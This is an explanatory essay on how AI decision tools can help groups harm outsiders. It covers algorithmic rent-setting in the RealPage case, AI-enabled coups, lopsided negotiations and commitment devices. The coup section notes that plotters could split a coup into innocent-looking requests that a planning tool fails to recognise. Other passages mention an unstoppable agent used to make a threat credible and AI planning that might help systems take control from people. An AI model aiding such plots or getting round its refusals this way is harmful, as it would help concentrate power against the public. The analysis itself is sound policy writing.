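A forecast can be accurate, free of manipulation and safe to publish, and still do harm because of what its users want, as when it helps the council protect the town by flooding the village downstream. The argument that such cases could make AI decision tools harmful overall has four premises:

1. The tools help groups reach their goals.
2. Some groups have goals that harm other people.
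3. Those groups will get the tools.
4. The extra harm they do will exceed the benefits of the tools elsewhere.

The first three premises show only that the tools will do some harm, as telephones and accounting also do. The conclusion depends on the comparison in the fourth premise, which nobody has measured.

Better decisions by a harmful group do not always lead to more harm. A government that wrongly expects a quick victory may start a war that it would have avoided with an accurate forecast. But an accurate forecast could also help it identify a neighbour it can defeat easily.

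Many harmful groups will get the tools because companies sell them to almost anyone who pays. Some groups will hesitate to use them. A dictator may not want software that collects honest opinions from subordinates, and each additional person who contributes to a criminal plan might report it. Ordinary businesses that harm their customers have fewer reasons to hesitate.

### A rent-setting tool shared by competitors

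Suppose two landlords each own 100 similar flats in the town. The table shows how many flats a landlord lets, and the monthly income, at two possible rents:

| | Other landlord charges 1,000 | Other landlord charges 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord charges 1,000 | 90 flats, 90,000 | 98 flats, 98,000 |
| Landlord charges 1,100 | 76 flats, 83,600 | 86 flats, 94,600 |

Each landlord earns more by charging 1,000, whatever the other does, so competition keeps rents at 1,000. If both charged 1,100, together they would earn 9,200 more a month. The tenants of the 172 occupied flats would pay 17,200 more, and eight more flats would stand empty. To do this, the landlords would normally have to make an illegal agreement and trust each other to keep it. Software that recommends 1,100 to both of them could largely replace that agreement and trust.

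In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, a Texas software company, accusing it of providing something similar. RealPage's software forecasts demand for flats and recommends rents. It estimates, for example, how likely a prospective tenant is to apply and a current one to renew. The plaintiffs added six property managers to the case in January 2025.

They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data, such as signed leases and renewal offers, and that the software used the data to advise all of them. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), rules called guardrails also overrode the models in ways that tended to raise rents. *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Algorithmic Pricing Scheme* quotes a RealPage executive who saw "greater good in everybody succeeding". It also quotes a landlord who liked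 the product because it used other subscribers' data, and who called this "classic price fixing".

RealPage denied wrongdoing. It argued that the rents tenants pay are typically lower than advertised rents, so using confidential data had led to lower rents and fewer empty flats. Landlords were also free to reject the software's recommendations. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted that the government acknowledged in its complaint that landlords rejected recommendations more often than they accepted them. Courts in private cases have found that this freedom weakens a claim of price-fixing.

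That admission is hard to reconcile with RealPage's guidance that clients were expected to follow about 80% to 95% of recommendations over time. The two sources may use different measures. But a recommendation can raise rents even if nobody follows it exactly. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which campaigns for competition, gives the example of software recommending that every landlord in a market raise rents by 20%. Each can then safely raise them by 10%, knowing that competitors have probably received similar advice.

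### Did the software raise rents?

The best evidence supports part of RealPage's defence and part of the government's case. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) compared apartment buildings that used pricing software with others in the same market between 2005 and 2019. Buildings with the software charged lower rents and had fewer empty flats during the recession of 2008 to 2010, but charged higher rents and had more empty flats during the recovery of 2014 to 2016. The software seems to have helped landlords respond faster to the market, which benefited some tenants during the recession.

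In neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software, those buildings charged more and had more empty flats. Faster responses alone don't explain this, because they should have moved rents and occupancy in the same direction as the software spread. Rising costs could have produced the same pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim also estimated how tenants choose between flats, and used this to test whether rents better fitted landlords maximising their own profits or their combined profits. Among landlords who used the same software, rents fitted combined profits better. They found no significant sign of coordination between users of different companies' software.

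The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper estimates an average of $25 a month per flat. That comes to about $1.3 billion a year across 4.2 million flats, although the paper gives $1.5 billion. In slides presented the same month, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated the effect at $53 a month. They say their findings do not prove collusion in the legal sense, and they did not have access to the algorithms.

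Sharing data can also change prices without collusion, because each landlord knows more about demand. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for distinguishing this effect from collusion, but the draft is preliminary. The distinction matters less to tenants than to a court, because tenants pay the higher rent either way.

### What the settlement changed

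RealPage settled with the Department of Justice in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). A federal judge had approved the deal by the following May (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). With limited exceptions, the software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. RealPage may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. It must not make recommendations hard to reject, and any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. An outside monitor will check compliance for three years.

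The American Antitrust Institute doubts that restricting the data is enough, because competitors who follow the same pricing rules can raise rents together without sharing any data. In the example of the two landlords, the software could recommend 1,100 to both without using confidential data. The Institute therefore asked the Department to keep monitoring rents after the settlement. This is a sensible test because it measures the effect on tenants rather than the software's inputs.

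Renters also brought class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). That is less than four months of the extra rent that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated, at $25 a month per flat. Several states are still pursuing their own claims. RealPage argued that the federal deal had settled the matter, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* describes the states' reply.

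A general-purpose AI adviser might have an effect similar to that of RealPage's older, narrower software, even if nobody designed it to. If two landlords asked the same chatbot what rent to charge, each could guess what it had told the other. Firms that share a tool may also share its mistakes, but here tenants are harmed when the tool succeeds in helping landlords charge more.

### Seizing power with fewer helpers

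People who try to seize power illegally usually need the cooperation of many others, who can refuse. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A leader with exclusive access to AI systems that are better strategists than humans could plan a coup without consulting generals or lawyers who might object. If AI systems also did the work of soldiers and officials, the leader would need even less human help.

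Suppose a plot needs five planners and fifteen commanders, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that all twenty cooperate is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If AI replaces the planners, the chance of full cooperation rises to 0.9¹⁵, or 21%. If it also replaces all but three of the commanders, the chance rises to 0.9³, or 73%.

In this example, most of the danger comes from AI that can replace commanders, not from AI that gives advice. A forecasting or planning tool can't carry out a coup, but good advice could help plotters choose whom to approach and when. Officers often join a coup because they expect it to succeed, so a trusted forecast of success could help it succeed, much as a forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run on it.

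Defenders can use the tools too. A parliament with a good forecaster might notice an unusual pattern of military appointments before anyone attempts a coup. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent institutions access to powerful AI, so that no leader has a monopoly on its advice. They also want AI systems to refuse to help with coups. But a council's planning tool might not recognise a coup if the plotters divided it into twenty innocent-looking requests about transport and staffing.

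### When one side knows more

Better forecasts can turn a bargain that would benefit both sides into one that harms the weaker side. Suppose the law allows the town to use its barriers only if the village agrees, and the two are negotiating a payment for the next 50 years. The barriers would save the town 50 million, net of their cost, and each flood would do 4 million in damage to the village.

The town's AI forecaster expects five floods, so the village should expect to lose 20 million, or 4 million per flood. If both sides know this, any payment between 20 million and 50 million leaves both better off. But the villagers remember only one flood in the past 50 years and expect one more. If the town offers 5 million, the villagers will think they are gaining 1 million, when they should expect a net loss of 15 million.

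A negotiation tool can help one side get a better deal even when both sides have the same forecast. Suppose the town's AI predicts, from the villagers' letters and past contracts, that they would accept 21 million. The town offers that amount, and the villagers accept because they don't know it could pay up to 50 million. Compared with no deal, the villagers gain 1 million and the town gains 29 million. The bargain is unfair, but the villagers are still better off than if they had refused, which was not true of the 5 million payment.

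Giving the village the flood forecast would prevent the worse of these deals at little cost. Giving it the same negotiation software would help less if the town could afford far more computing power or had better data about the village than the village had about the town. The 80,000 Hours article predicts that AI will help negotiators by simulating thousands of hours of negotiation. A side that can run ten times as many simulations may have an advantage, though each extra simulation probably helps less than the one before.

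*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Allan Dafoe and colleagues, 2020) points out that the skills people need to cooperate also help them deceive and threaten one another. If the town understood what the villagers fear, it could use that knowledge to design a fair plan or to choose a false promise they would believe.

Commitment also has two uses, since it can make both threats and promises credible. Suppose the town threatens to close an ambulance service it shares with the village unless the village signs. The villagers may not believe it, because closing the service would hurt the town too. If the town lets an AI agent cancel the ambulance contract on Friday unless the village has signed, and nobody can stop the agent, the threat becomes credible. The same kind of agent could release compensation automatically after every flood, which might persuade villagers who would otherwise doubt the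 town's promise to pay.

Threats can do good. For example, laws work partly because the state threatens to fine people who break them. So whether a commitment device does good depends on what its owner commits to, and the developer of a general-purpose device can't know that beforehand.

### Agreement at outsiders' expense

A group can also treat outsiders worse because its members have resolved their disagreements. Suppose an AI mediator gets all five residents to accept barriers every spring, provided Mill Lane has pumps. The pumps send even more water to the village. Before that agreement, the fifth resident's objection might have delayed the barriers and unintentionally protected the villagers.

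The mediator gave the minority real influence and produced a result that every member of the group approved of. Nobody consulted the villagers, because they were not members. Even accurate measures of how fairly a tool treats its participants can't detect the harm to the villagers.

A 2003 review by Tim Wildschut and colleagues found that groups generally compete more than individuals do in games where both sides would gain by cooperating, which gives some reason for concern. But a 2008 experiment by Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv distinguished wanting to help one's own group from wanting to hurt another. People could give money to a fund that helped only their own group, or to one that also took money from another group. Almost all the contributions went to the first fund. When members could talk beforehand, they helped their own group more but did not harm the other group more.

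People in that experiment could help their group without harming anyone else. The council may not be able to, because its barriers protect the town by moving the water elsewhere. If it could store the water in an empty meadow upstream, better coordination among the townspeople might not harm the village and might even help it. A mediator could be told to look for such options and to state who would be harmed by each plan. Inviting some villagers to take part would be more reliable, since they know which of their cellars flood.

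### Do unscrupulous people gain more?

Having more ways to reach their goals doesn't mean that unscrupulous people will benefit most from better decision tools, although this is a common argument. A dishonest company can use every method an honest one can, plus dishonest ones, so its best option is at least as good, judged purely by its own goals. But a tool may still improve the honest company's decisions by as much or more.

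Whether a tool helps honest or dishonest companies more depends on which methods it improves. Suppose an honest bid for a contract earns a company 10 and bribery earns 13, after allowing for the risk of punishment. If a tool improves honest bids so that they earn 14, the honest company gains 4. The dishonest company switches from bribery to an honest bid and gains only 1, and there is one fewer bribe. If the tool instead helps companies hide bribes, so that bribery earns 20, the dishonest company gains 7 and the honest one gains nothing.

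Some tools may well help harmful groups more than others. Honest companies can already enforce their contracts in court, but members of a cartel can't sue a partner who cuts prices. Software that checks whether everyone is keeping to a deal could therefore help a cartel more than it helps honest companies. Governments have a similar problem enforcing arms control agreements, though, so the same software could also help to prevent a war.

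Using the tools can also leave evidence. The government used internal documents and sworn testimony in its case against RealPage, and investigators could use a log of recommendations to check whether rents moved together. Criminals who run an AI system on their own computers can delete its records, so such evidence offers less protection against the people who most need watching.

### How much damage a few groups can do

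80,000 Hours argues that malice is uncommon and that most harm comes from error, but this leaves out ordinary self-interest. Landlords can raise rents together without wishing anyone harm, and correcting their mistakes would only help them choose a more profitable rent.

Even if few of a tool's users are malicious, the harm they do with it can outweigh the benefits to everyone else. Suppose 1,000 groups use a tool, and 990 of them mean well and gain 1 million each. The other ten each do an extra 20 million of damage. The total benefit is then 990 million and the total harm is 200 million. But if one of the ten is a government that uses the tool to start a war that does 10 billion of damage, the harm is about ten times the benefit.

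A few conflicts can account for most deaths from violence. The scientist Lewis Fry Richardson counted deaths from wars, murders and other violent quarrels between 1820 and 1945, and the two world wars accounted for about 60% of them. We could therefore learn very little about a tool's total effect from an average over all users.

But large benefits may also come from just a few groups. If one of the 990 well-meaning groups is a government that avoids a war costing 10 billion because of a better forecast, the benefits outweigh the harm again. Powerful groups can also do great damage by mistake, which accurate advice could prevent, so counting only the malicious groups understates the benefits. The net effect depends mainly on which governments and large companies use the tools, and what they use them for.

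80,000 Hours accepts that the tools could in extreme cases enable a dangerous power grab, and that the most powerful groups will get better technology by default. It proposes making the tools widely available and helping key institutions use them, so that no single group gains a dangerous advantage. This could work well for the village's negotiation with the town, and for a parliament that needs to watch its president.

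Wide access is much less effective against collusion. RealPage had about 80% of the market for its kind of software, according to the Department of Justice, and Calder-Wang and Kim found higher rents where more landlords used the same product. Giving that product to the remaining landlords would have made matters worse. Tenants would have needed a different tool, perhaps one that found them cheaper flats or helped them bargain together, and even that could do little if few flats were available.

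Wide access also increases the number of harmful groups that have the tools. The benefits may outweigh this risk for a tool that mostly helps people defend themselves, such as a fact checker. They may not for a tool that finds the weakest point in an opponent's defences, because an attacker needs only one weak point while the defender has to protect every point. 80,000 Hours is generally optimistic, but it recommends judging each tool by its own risks of misuse.

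### Speeding up dangerous abilities

Work on decision tools could also make AI systems dangerous sooner, whoever uses the tools. According to 80,000 Hours, the work could attract more attention and money to AI in general, and better forecasting could make AI systems better at planning, which might help them take control from people.

Its main reply is that any extra excitement would be tiny compared with the billions companies already spend on building advanced AI. If 300 people worked on decision tools at $300,000 a year each, the total would be $90 million, less than 1% of even a $10 billion budget. This reply is a convincing answer to the worry about money and attention.

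This argument is less convincing for the worry about planning, because spending is a poor measure of what an idea contributes. A small team could discover a training method that every large company then copies. The claim that a few hundred people could greatly improve society's decisions is also in tension with the claim that they would barely affect what AI can do. Both could be true if these people mostly applied existing models, for example by designing a clearer display for councillors or helping a ministry check its forecasts.

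Better forecasts of what each possible action would cause are more worrying, because an AI system needs them to plan. The council also needs them to decide whether to put up its barriers, so one of the most useful improvements for the council is also one of the closest to the dangerous ability. Fact checkers carry less of this risk, and 80,000 Hours recommends such lower-risk projects over tools that rely on strategic planning or persuasion.

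80,000 Hours also argues that some acceleration could be worth it if the tools arrive in time to help people manage the dangers. Suppose a project brings forward both a reliable way to verify safety agreements and the AI systems those agreements are meant to control. If the verification method arrives six months earlier and the dangerous systems one week earlier, governments gain almost six months to prepare. If a new forecasting method brings both forward by six months, they gain no time.
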